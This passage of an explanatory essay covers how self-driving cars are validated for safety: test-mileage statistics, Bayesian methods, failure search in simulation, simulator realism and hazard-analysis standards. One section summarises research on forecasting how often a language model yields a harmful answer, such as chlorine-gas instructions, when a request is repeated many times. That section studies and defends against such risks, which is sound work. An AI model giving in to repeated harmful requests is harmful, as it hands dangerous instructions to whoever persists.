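| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | About 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | About 0 | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after every kind seen is fixed | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

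Suppose two cars fail at the same rate during a test. The first has few kinds of failure, so its engineers see each kind about ten times and can fix them all. The second has far more kinds, most of them too rare to appear in the test. Its engineers make nearly ten times as many repairs, but the car becomes only about 1 per cent safer. The difference shows up in the Good-Turing estimate of the share of failures that come from kinds not yet seen, which is close to zero for the first car and about 99 per cent for the second.

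Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of very rare event that together they make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, concludes that in this case a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a later essay by Koopman, compares the problem to studying a million lottery tickets to learn what a lottery pays. The sample would probably not include the grand prize, the payout that matters most.

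Many of his rare cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. A person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting at a junction, or a road worker about to turn the sign to "slow". A car may have trained on thousands of people, poles and stop signs without learning to tell these two apart. He adds that retraining on a known case may not fix it. He suspects that end-to-end learning is part of the reason, though he calls this speculation.

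Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides. The failures that have led to recalls don't fit either extreme neatly. Waymo's problems with construction zones returned after a first round of measures, and its cars hit chains and gates as well as poles, which suggests that there are some large clusters of failures worth fixing. If one repair covers a family of related cases, including some that nobody has seen, it achieves more than Koopman's arithmetic implies. A company with a large fleet could measure how heavy its own tail is by tracking the share of failures in each release that are of a new kind.

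### Evidence from last month's software

All these calculations assume that the cars being tested are the same as the cars that will carry passengers. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), road testing supports a claim about reliability only if the test cars run the same version of the software as the cars in service. But companies update their software often, and Koopman warns that each update, or each change in the streets where the cars drive, may invalidate earlier experience.

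Applied strictly, this rule would leave very little evidence. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks (the interval is invented). Each version then drives eight million miles. Even if nobody died during those miles, we could conclude only that the death rate was below about 37 per 100 million miles, which is 34 times the human rate.

Miles driven on earlier software probably still count for something, because most updates leave much of the system unchanged. But to use those miles as evidence about the new version, engineers need to know what the update left unchanged, and in an opaque system they can't easily tell. For instance, millions of miles on Waymo's earlier software could not have revealed the school bus fault introduced in its August 2025 release. The problem is worse with a retrained network, because networks that score equally well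 can behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

Fixing a fault causes the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix might do. Engineers have to run a repaired program for a long time without a failure before they can trust it even as much as they did before the fault appeared. A company that responds well to failures will therefore less often leave its cars unchanged for long enough to measure their reliability.

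*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) suggests one way to preserve some of the old evidence. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, separate from its learned components, that can bring it to a safe stop. If that subsystem largely determines the car's safety and stays the same, the overall failure rate might remain roughly constant while the learned parts change. The paper calls this only a first approximation, because new learned software makes new mistakes, and the safety subsystem may not catch those as well as it caught the old ones.

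### Counting milder events

The simplest way to reduce the miles needed is to count events more common than deaths. Counting reported injuries instead reduces every requirement in Kalra and Paddock's table about seventyfold. Detecting a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate takes 161 million miles, which a fleet the size of Waymo's can drive in about a year and a half.

To draw conclusions about deaths from this, one has to assume that milder events and fatal ones rise and fall together. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, but an ADS fails in different ways, so its ratio may be different. It might prevent most low-speed collisions by driving cautiously and braking quickly, and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes. The earlier minor crashes of Uber's test cars, for example, gave little warning of the fatal one in Tempe.

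Milder events are also harder to compare with human driving. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 per cent of crashes may go unreported, while a robotaxi's sensors record every scrape. A comparison that ignores this difference makes the robotaxi look worse than it is. But Koopman notes that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing their cars' easy miles with a human average that includes difficult ones.

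Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the software, are even more common. Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and checked each model's forecasts against what happened next. They found this useful for planning tests, but they warn that treating disengagements as a measure of safety is wrong and possibly dangerous. A company could reduce disengagements by telling its drivers to step in less often. Drivers who have come to trust the software may also be slower to act when it fails.

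### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test miles. The engineers state how probable they consider each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities using the test results. When there are few or no failures, however, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the starting ones, and few people could defend a precise starting probability for every possible rate.

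Zhao and colleagues' method, called conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less. In their example, the engineers' only main claim is that they are 90 per cent sure the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Of all the sets of starting probabilities that fit this claim, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

If the test produces no deaths, the least favourable case assigns a 90 per cent probability to a death rate exactly at the engineers' target and 10 per cent to a rate just above the human one. The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. A car at the target rate has about a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate has about a 47 per cent chance. A test of that length without a death is thus 2.1 times as likely with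 the safe car, which raises the odds to 19 to 1. The engineers therefore need 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

If the engineers were only 10 per cent sure at the start, the odds would begin at 1 to 9 and the test would need 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure. If they were 95 per cent sure, the odds would begin at 19 to 1 and the formula would require no driving. The required mileage therefore depends mostly on how sure the engineers are at the start. The method never supports a claim that the death rate is below their original target, however far the car drives.

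The method depends on having good reasons for that starting belief of 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation or on proofs about a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning. This is reasonable if the subsystem can prevent most deaths, but much harder to justify if safety depends on a neural network detecting the pedestrian first. The follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), acknowledges that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance. Opacity therefore makes road evidence more necessary, and it also increases the amount needed because it weakens the starting belief.

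### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this information for language models by measuring the probability that each request will produce a particular harmful answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. Even a small probability matters, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats it thousands of times. The paper then uses the highest probabilities found in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of requests.

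Suppose, for example, that the riskiest 1 per cent of test requests each have at least a one in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least one in 10^4. Making the group ten times smaller has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the next two exponents are about 2.7 and 1.8. The riskiest one in 10,000 requests would then each have at least about a one in 460 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest one in 100,000 at least about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would probably include none from either group.

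The real method fits a straight line to transformed probabilities for the ten riskiest requests. It extrapolates using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues tested it by using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, the more serious error for safety, 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low about twice as often.

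This works only if the pattern among the ten worst cases continues beyond them, and with only ten points, chance can tilt the line. The requests in use also have to resemble those in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success in forecasting risk on unseen requests, but the test and the unseen requests came from one pool of 309 questions, each paraphrased 25 times. Real users' requests would differ much more from those in the test. In driving, the corresponding problem is distribution shift.

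A robotaxi company could try the same approach with near misses, for example by recording the smallest gap in every encounter with a pedestrian and extrapolating to a gap of zero. This might well predict how often a car that passes close to pedestrians will hit one. It would be less useful for a car that keeps a generous distance from every pedestrian it detects and then fails to detect one, because the gaps it leaves around detected pedestrians don't show how often it will miss one. Jones and colleagues also had to choose the harmful behaviour before they could measure it, so their method can forecast the rate of a known kind of failure but can't discover a new kind. They could also easily put the same request to a model many times, whereas a driving team can repeat an encounter with a pedestrian thousands of times only in simulation.

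## Searching for failures in simulation

A driving simulator computes how a car and everything around it move, and gives the driving software simulated sensor data or a list of simulated objects. Simulating a rare event takes no more resources than simulating an ordinary one, so engineers can search for dangerous situations instead of driving millions of miles to encounter them.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks. Falsification searches for any scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in real traffic. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails. All three tasks treat the driving software as a black box, so the same methods work on hand-written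 code and on an opaque neural network.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a robotaxi is passing a parked van at 40 km/h when a woman steps out from behind it. The engineers first choose which parameters to vary, such as how far ahead of the car she appears, how fast she walks and how wet the road is. Setting a value for each parameter defines one concrete test, x.

Next, engineers state a safety requirement, for example that the car must stay more than half a metre from the pedestrian while it is moving. If the requirement also applied when the car was stationary, a pedestrian brushing against it would count as a failure. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually", so that a computer can check them. This one would be written as `always (gap > 0.5 m or speed = 0)`.

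A pass or fail result gives a search little information about what to try next, so the engineers also need a score for how near the car came to breaking the requirement. Here the score could be the smallest gap while the car was moving, minus half a metre. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 40 km/h in about 14.4 metres. If the woman appears 20 metres ahead and stays in its path, it stops 5.6 metres short of her and scores 5.1. At 16 metres it scores 1.1. Both runs pass, but the score is lower at the shorter distance, so it makes sense to try one shorter still. At 14 metres the car hits her.

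Real driving software has no such simple formula, so each score takes a full simulation, and the engineers need a search method that uses few of them. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the scenarios with the lowest scores, combines them and changes some values at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next scenario, which suits slow simulators. Simulated annealing makes random changes to one scenario. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and accepts one that raises it by d metres with probability e^(−βd), where β is a setting. If β is 1, it accepts a rise of one metre 37 per cent of the time. Accepting some rises helps because collisions may lie in several separate regions. For example, the car might hit people who walk briskly and people who run, but not those who jog.

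Falsification can also produce collisions that no driver could have avoided, from which we learn nothing about the software. This would happen if the woman appeared five metres ahead. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by calculating the hardest scenario that is still physically manageable. In this example, she would appear about 15 metres ahead, and if the car still hit her, the software would be at fault.

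### The most likely failure

To rank failures, engineers need a probability distribution p(x) over scenarios x, which they build from recorded traffic or expert judgement. They then look for the most probable scenario that ends in failure. A collision with a woman who walks out normally and hesitates is more urgent than one with someone sprinting on sheet ice because it is more likely, even if the car handles both equally badly.

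In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent carries out this search by controlling the car's surroundings. It decides, say every tenth of a second, whether the pedestrian speeds up, slows down or turns. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. At each step its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the move it chose, and it gets a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. It therefore learns to cause failures through the most probable behaviour it can find.

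The logarithm is there to turn the product of successive moves' probabilities into a sum. If a crossing consists of ten moves, each with a probability of 0.5, its overall probability is about 0.001. If nine of the moves have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.01, the overall probability is about 0.004. The agent would therefore choose the crossing with one very unlikely move over the one that is slightly odd throughout.

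Searching for failures in simulation depends on a good model of how people behave. A model that treats every tenth of a second as independent will rate repeated hesitation as extremely unlikely, although undecided people behave that way. The search agent may also cause the same crash again and again. Corso and colleagues explain that Corso and Kochenderfer tried searching for a short description that covers many failures instead of a single one. An invented example is "the pedestrian pauses and then speeds up". Engineers learn more from such a description than from one crash, because it identifies the trigger.

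### Estimating how often the car fails

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw N scenarios at random from p(x), run them and divide the number of failures by N. If the true probability p is small, the estimate has a standard error of about √(p/N), which is 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. For a relative error of 10 per cent, engineers therefore need 100/p runs. If the car fails in one crossing in a million, they need 100 million runs. At a minute each, these would take 190 years on one computer or ten weeks on a thousand, and the engineers would have to repeat them all for the next release.

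Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous ones are more common. Each failure then counts for less, to correct for the exaggeration:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. Suppose that in real traffic one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out less than 15 metres ahead of the car, and the engineers make this happen in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of them end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a collision is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about five million runs to produce 50 collisions.

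The estimate can be badly wrong if the engineers exaggerate the wrong danger. Suppose the car also fails to detect one ordinary pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because of her clothes. There is a 95 per cent chance that none of the other 500 runs, each with a weight of about 2, contains such a case. If none does, the estimate will be about eleven times too low. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign of a poorly chosen q(x), but here every observed collision has a small weight, so the estimate looks precise.

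The ideal q(x) would generate only failures, in proportion to how likely each is in real driving. Building it would require already knowing the failure probability that engineers want to estimate, so practical methods approximate it in stages. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of scenarios, selects the worst few per cent, shifts q(x) towards them and repeats.

Subset simulation, which Corso and colleagues call multilevel splitting, breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. With falling score levels s1, s2 and so on, and failure at a score below zero:

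P(failure) = P(score < s1) × P(score < s2, given score < s1) × … × P(score < 0, given score < the last level)

The engineers might start with 1,000 random crossings and keep the 100 worst, which all score below 6 metres. They make small random changes to these, accepting only changed versions that still score below 6 metres, until they have 1,000 again. The worst 100 of the new set might score below 3 metres, and so on. Each stage multiplies the probability by 0.1. If the collisions begin after six stages, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1^6, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs plus any they rejected.

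The comparison with 100 million runs overstates the method's advantage, because its result is less precise. Each stage has an error of about 9.5 per cent, and the six together have an error of about 23 per cent, which plain sampling could match with 19 million runs. The true error is larger, because the runs in each later stage are all derived from the same 100 and resemble one another.

Subset simulation also needs near misses that lead to the failure. A car that sometimes brakes too late will provide them, because it nearly hits many people for every one it hits. Another car might stop well short of everyone it detects but fail to detect a woman in a grey coat in front of a grey van. It would stop well short of her if her coat were a darker or lighter grey, so the first stage might discard all the crossings most similar to the failure.

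### Traffic trained to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes the best-known speed-up. The researchers trained the simulated drivers around a test car to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply, at the right moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this badly because almost nothing in a normal hour of driving is relevant to a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined up the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle testing, gives a driver running a red light as an example of what remained.

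The trained traffic made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as natural traffic. The method corrects for the exaggerated danger much as importance sampling does. The researchers also tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic.

If such a speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, it would reduce them to between 2,750 and 275,000. Those miles would establish a crash rate among simulated drivers who behave like the recorded ones. They would include a pickup towed backwards across two lanes, like the one that triggered Waymo's collisions in Phoenix, only if the traffic model could produce it.

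### Near misses, software agents and root causes

More recent work tries to find more failures in a limited number of runs. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, start with simulations in which nothing went wrong. Their tool, Foresee, uses the vehicles' recorded positions, speeds and turning to find moments when another road user's path crossed or nearly crossed the car's. It then reruns a short clip around each of the riskiest moments with one thing changed. In one case, a slow vehicle had crossed the car's path without a collision. When Foresee replaced it with a faster model, the two vehicles collided.

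Naziri and colleagues ran 34,416 simulations in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, and recorded more than 609 failures. Foresee exposed 129 per cent more failures than picking moments at random and was 2.5 times as fast. Compared with SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor, it exposed 38 per cent more failures and was 1.4 times as fast. These gains are useful, but Foresee looks only for collisions and needs a near miss to start from, so it shares the weakness of subset simulation.

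*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the search for failures among several software agents. One uses a large language model to write scenarios with fog, rain, night or dusk. The simulator runs each scenario twice, once with accurate information about the traffic and once with errors added. A second agent compares the two runs, and an orchestrator uses the results to choose what to try next. The researchers compared the coordinated system with the same two agents working without coordination, and with the scenario writer alone.

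| Setting and measure | Coordinated agents | Uncoordinated agents | Scenario writer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, failures per 100 scenarios | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| Highway, types of failure | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Roundabout, failures per 100 scenarios | 52 | 58 | 38 |
| Roundabout, types of failure | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Coordination greatly increased the number of failures found on the highway. It found slightly fewer on the roundabout, but this may be chance, as each setting had only 50 iterations. The number of failure types hardly changed in either setting, so the result gives no evidence that coordination finds new kinds of failure. This measure is crude, however, because there were only five possible types, including collisions and lane departures. The simulator was also very simple, and the car followed fixed rules instead of using a learned driving model.

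Many of the failures found in simulation may come from a few faults. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. They read its code to find the driving situations it distinguishes and the transitions between them, then combined these transitions with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles. In 20,635 tests, they recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, in which the car crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its trip. They sorted these into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes. Patching four of the causes removed those problems without apparent side effects.

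Opaque systems make this kind of debugging difficult. Kim, Han and colleagues could trace 520 behaviours to 15 causes because people had written the planner as a hierarchy of named scenes, stages and tasks. With an end-to-end network, the same search might have produced 520 failures and no list of causes. Even with this planner, the tests exercised only 63 per cent of the decision outcomes in the code.

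### Worlds generated by learned models

The other road users in a simulator often follow a script or simple rules, and may not react to the test car as people would. Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers instead. *RiskFlow* (2026) describes a method that steers such a model towards dangerous situations as it generates a scenario, without retraining it.

A learned world model can also generate the test environment. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses one for closed-loop testing, in which the surroundings respond to what the car does. Its developers created training scenarios from recorded scenes, fine-tuned a driving model in them and tested it on 1,000 other scenes. They report that the fine-tuned model drove more safely and efficiently than a leading end-to-end model.

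The same world model produced both the training scenarios and the test, so the fine-tuned driver had trained in a world with the same quirks as the test, while the driver it was compared with apparently had not. Running both in an unrelated simulator would show how much of the fine-tuned driver's advantage remained. The world model is also opaque. If its training recordings contain few children running into the road, it may depict them poorly, and engineers cannot reliably predict that either.

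### From the simulator to the road

A failure in simulation may be an artefact of the simulator. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking such failures against real recordings. Engineers write the scenario as a short program, and an algorithm finds the recordings that match it. If the software detects real pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, its failure to detect simulated ones was probably caused by the artificial images. The rarest scenarios most need checking but are the least likely to appear in the recordings.

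*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead runs each failing scenario in three simulators and accepts the failure as valid only if it occurs in all three. This should remove many false alarms, but it could also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator can reproduce. It would also keep a false failure caused by a flaw that all three share, such as camera images that are too clean.

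The most direct check is to stage the scenario on a track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did so with a real car running Apollo. The car broke the safety requirement in five of eight runs based on two scenarios that had failed in simulation. In one of those five, it braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and finally hit it. Of the runs based on scenarios that had been safe or marginally safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track.

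Simulation clearly picked out dangerous scenarios in this case. But a result of five out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 90 per cent, and repeated runs of the same test differed widely. In one test, the smallest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 metres. In another, which had been safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian. A simulator that gives one distance for each scenario does not show this variation.

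Simulators can also miss failures. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared driving in simulation with driving a small-scale physical car and found that some failures of the car's neural networks appeared only in the physical world. The physical car also followed its line less closely, probably because of changing light, friction and delays in its mechanical parts. The paper suggests using the network's own uncertainty to decide which successful simulations to repeat with the real car, starting with the most uncertain. This helps find failures where the network is uncertain, but it could miss cases where the network is wrong with high confidence.

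*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a comparison of simulation, real driving and mixed reality, which Feng and colleagues used on their tracks. Real driving was the most realistic but the most expensive and the hardest to control, and mixed reality fell between the other two. A company therefore has to choose a few scenarios for the more expensive tests.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, treat this as a statistical problem. They combine many cheap tests on a proxy, such as a simulator, with a few expensive tests on the target system. A learned model predicts the target's risk in n scenarios similar to the one under consideration, and the proxy's results correct the prediction:

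corrected risk = (average predicted risk in the n scenarios) − β × (average proxy risk in those n scenarios) + β × (average proxy risk in k other similar scenarios)

The factor β grows with the correlation between the two systems. Suppose the predicted risk averages 0.40 over the n scenarios, while the proxy risk averages 0.50 in those scenarios and 0.40 in the others. The n scenarios were evidently harder than usual, so with a β of 0.5 the corrected risk falls by half the difference, to 0.35. The method also favours scenarios unlike those already tested, so that it doesn't use up its simulations finding the same failure again.

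On the driving dataset nuPlan, the proxy was a recording that did not react to the car, and the target was a simulation that did. At one severity threshold, 32 per cent of the roughly 150 scenarios the method chose were failures, compared with 27 per cent for a rival method and just over 20 per cent for random choice. The proxy contributed little to this gain, because its results correlated only weakly (about 0.15) with the predicted risk in the regions where failures occurred.

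The test on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings with a synthetic copy, better reflects the gap between simulator and road. The correlation there was about 0.5. With the proxy, 24 per cent of the chosen scenarios were failures at the lower threshold, compared with 14 per cent without it for the same number of predictions. The share of failures that the learned model recognised rose from 18 to 49 per cent. A version that did not look for variety found failures in 32 per cent of its scenarios, but they were much more alike.

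Based on these correlations, any company could test its own simulator by running a sample of scenarios both in simulation and on a track and measuring how well the results agree. It would measure agreement separately for the dangerous scenarios, because good agreement on ordinary driving is weak evidence that the simulator can predict failures.

### Parameters nobody thought to vary

A search can find only failures that some setting of its parameters can produce. In the van example, the engineers varied the pedestrian's distance, her speed and the road surface. If the simulator gave the planner a perfect list of objects, the search could not show what happens when the perception system stops detecting her.

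In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) vary this missing factor by inserting errors into the information passed from perception to the software that controls the car. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with such errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift, another kind of position error, reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

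The car covers 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so if perception takes an extra half second to report the pedestrian behind the van, the distance the car needs rises from 14.4 to about 20 metres. This sort of test identifies dangerous errors without requiring anyone to understand the network that makes them, but it does not show how often a real network makes them. It also covers only the errors the researchers thought of. None of the six is a classification that keeps changing, which is the error Uber's software made in Tempe.

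Adding parameters makes the search harder. If each parameter has ten values, three parameters give 1,000 combinations to test and twenty give 10^20. Engineers can measure coverage, which here means how evenly the tests fill the space of possible scenarios, not how many neurons they activate. But high coverage applies only to the parameters the engineers chose, so a search with no parameter for clothing could cover its whole space without including anyone in a hat.

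### What practitioners at one carmaker use

Song, Nouri and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at an unnamed carmaker to assess this kind of research. The practitioners first proposed 12 open questions about testing and rated them out of five. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4, were how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that such testing is complete. The next, at 4.2, was whether a simulator is credible. The researchers selected 17 papers from 1,389, then collected the practitioners' views of each. The table gives a selection.

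| Approach | What the practitioners thought |
|---|---|
| Subset simulation with traffic learned from real data | They already use similar techniques, but find them hard to apply with many parameters |
| Hardest manageable conflicts, calculated from braking limits | Highly valuable, because differences between systems show up best near the limit |
| Evolutionary search that stops varying less important parameters | Highly useful for managing a growing collection of scenarios |
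| Groups of surrounding vehicles trained to create risky situations | Highly relevant to their move towards traffic that reacts |
| Misleading patterns on a pedestrian's T-shirt | Highly relevant, because they had seen similar problems |
| Changes to the surroundings chosen to make the car break requirements | Hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| Tiny changes to the pixels of camera images | Doubtful that a real camera would record them |
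| Dangerous videos generated in several stages | Promising, but hard to fit into existing tools |
| Deadlocks among several self-driving cars | Less critical than collisions and not a current priority |

They mainly wanted realism, so they preferred methods that learn from real traffic or restrict what the simulated road users may do. This is sensible, because a search that rewards collisions will use whatever behaviour produces them, realistic or not. Foresee, for example, can give a nearby vehicle any steering angle that CARLA accepts. A simulator will accept a swerve that no driver would make, although Naziri and colleagues treat staying within CARLA's limits as a guarantee of realism. If engineers then train the car to avoid such swerves, it may become needlessly cautious around normal traffic.

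Filtering out unrealistic failures can also exclude too much. The practitioners had seen clothing colours make a car partly or entirely miss a pedestrian, though the T-shirt pattern may sound like the least realistic attack in the table. A person was thrown in front of a Cruise car, which somebody might also have dismissed as unrealistic beforehand. It would be safer to use realism to decide which failures to fix first, and to discard only those that are physically impossible.

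The low priority given to deadlocks is also questionable, because Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. The practitioners did say that tests for deadlocks may become more relevant for larger groups of vehicles.

Some methods did not appeal to the company's staff because many of its scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely change, and because its tools do not yet support large-scale simulation of arbitrary scenarios. These are the opinions of staff at one company, who judged most methods from a presentation and had not tried them. Another company with better tools might adopt more. Only one of the 17 papers addressed completeness, and the practitioners still did not know how much coverage would be enough.

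### Rerunning old scenarios on new software

Once a company has fixed a failure, it can rerun the scenario on every new release, a practice programmers call regression testing. This is useful for learned components because retraining can bring back an old fault even when no one has changed the relevant code. Engineers can catch the fault this way without knowing why it returned.

A single pass is weak evidence if the car's behaviour varies from run to run. If a release fails a scenario 10 per cent of the time, engineers would have to run the test 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Other road users in old recordings don't react to the car, so if the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it. If engineers also use the stored scenarios for training, a pass may show only that the network has learned those particular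 cases. They can reduce this risk by keeping some variations out of the training data.

A test collection is most likely to miss a new interaction between features that worked well separately. Waymo says its school bus fault was new in the August 2025 release, so it would have had no earlier failure of that kind to turn into a test. The collection might have included a stopped school bus for some other reason, but the faulty release would have passed any test that ended once the car had stopped, because the car moved off afterwards.

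Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Software with 50 features that might affect one another has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each would need many scenarios. Engineers can test only the pairs that seem most likely to conflict, but then they again rely on somebody to think of the problem.

Comparing two releases avoids some of this. Song, Nouri and colleagues describe CoCoMagic, which searches for scenarios in which one version of the software breaks rules that the other follows. The rules describe how the car's behaviour should change when the scenario does. For instance, adding rain should not make the car drive faster. One part of the search develops scenarios, another develops changes to them, and the method keeps the combinations on which the two versions differ most. The practitioners thought it could support their regression testing. A search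 like this might have found that Waymo's August release pulled away where the previous one waited, if the simulation had included school buses and the rules had required the car to stay stopped for them.

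## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Every search in simulation starts from something a person has described, such as a parameter to vary or a rule the car must not break. Many of these descriptions come from hazard analysis, in which experts list the ways a system could hurt people, ideally before anyone tests it. The company can then combine the analysis with its test results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

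### Parts that break

ISO 26262, an international standard from 2011, covers harm caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may be a failed sensor or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its specification. For each function, such as braking, analysts ask what would happen if the car didn't do it, did it too late or did it when it shouldn't.

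Analysts rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (up to 4), and for how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (up to 3). If no rating is zero, their sum determines how strict the engineering must be. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Losing all braking in city traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3, which puts it at level D. In a driverless car nobody can take the wheel, so analysts usually have to give a 3 for how hard the harm is to avoid.

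At level D, random hardware faults should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can often show this by calculation. Suppose the car has two separate braking circuits, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 100 million, at the limit. This reasoning does not apply to learned components. A neural network does not wear out at a known rate, and two networks that learned from the same recordings may miss the same pedestrian, so multiplying their error rates could make the pair look far safer than it is.

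### Parts that work but fall short

After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Exponent found that no hardware or software fault had contributed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. This means avoiding harm when nothing is broken but the design, a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups. The examples here are invented, except the last, which follows Waymo's account of its school bus recall.

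| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car waits for a school bus in clear weather, and engineers have tested this | Low sun hides the bus's flashing lights, and engineers know that the car may then drive on |
| Unknown | The car would wait for a bus with an unusual paint scheme, but nobody has checked | The car drives off because its software classes it as blocking the bus |

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the design or by narrowing the operational design domain, for instance by keeping the car off the road when the sun is low. They shrink the unknown unsafe group by looking for new triggers through analysis, scenario search and test driving. Each trigger they find moves a scenario into the known group, where they can address it. They stop when they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so engineers have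 to infer the risk, perhaps from how rarely testing finds a new kind of failure.

A software update can suddenly enlarge the unknown unsafe group, although diagrams of this process usually show it shrinking as work goes on. If Waymo is right that its August 2025 release introduced the fault, the release made some previously safe encounters with school buses unsafe. Engineers who had already tested those encounters would have had little reason to test them again.

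### Staying stopped for a school bus

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if every part works as designed. An analysis of "stay stopped for a school bus" might go as follows.

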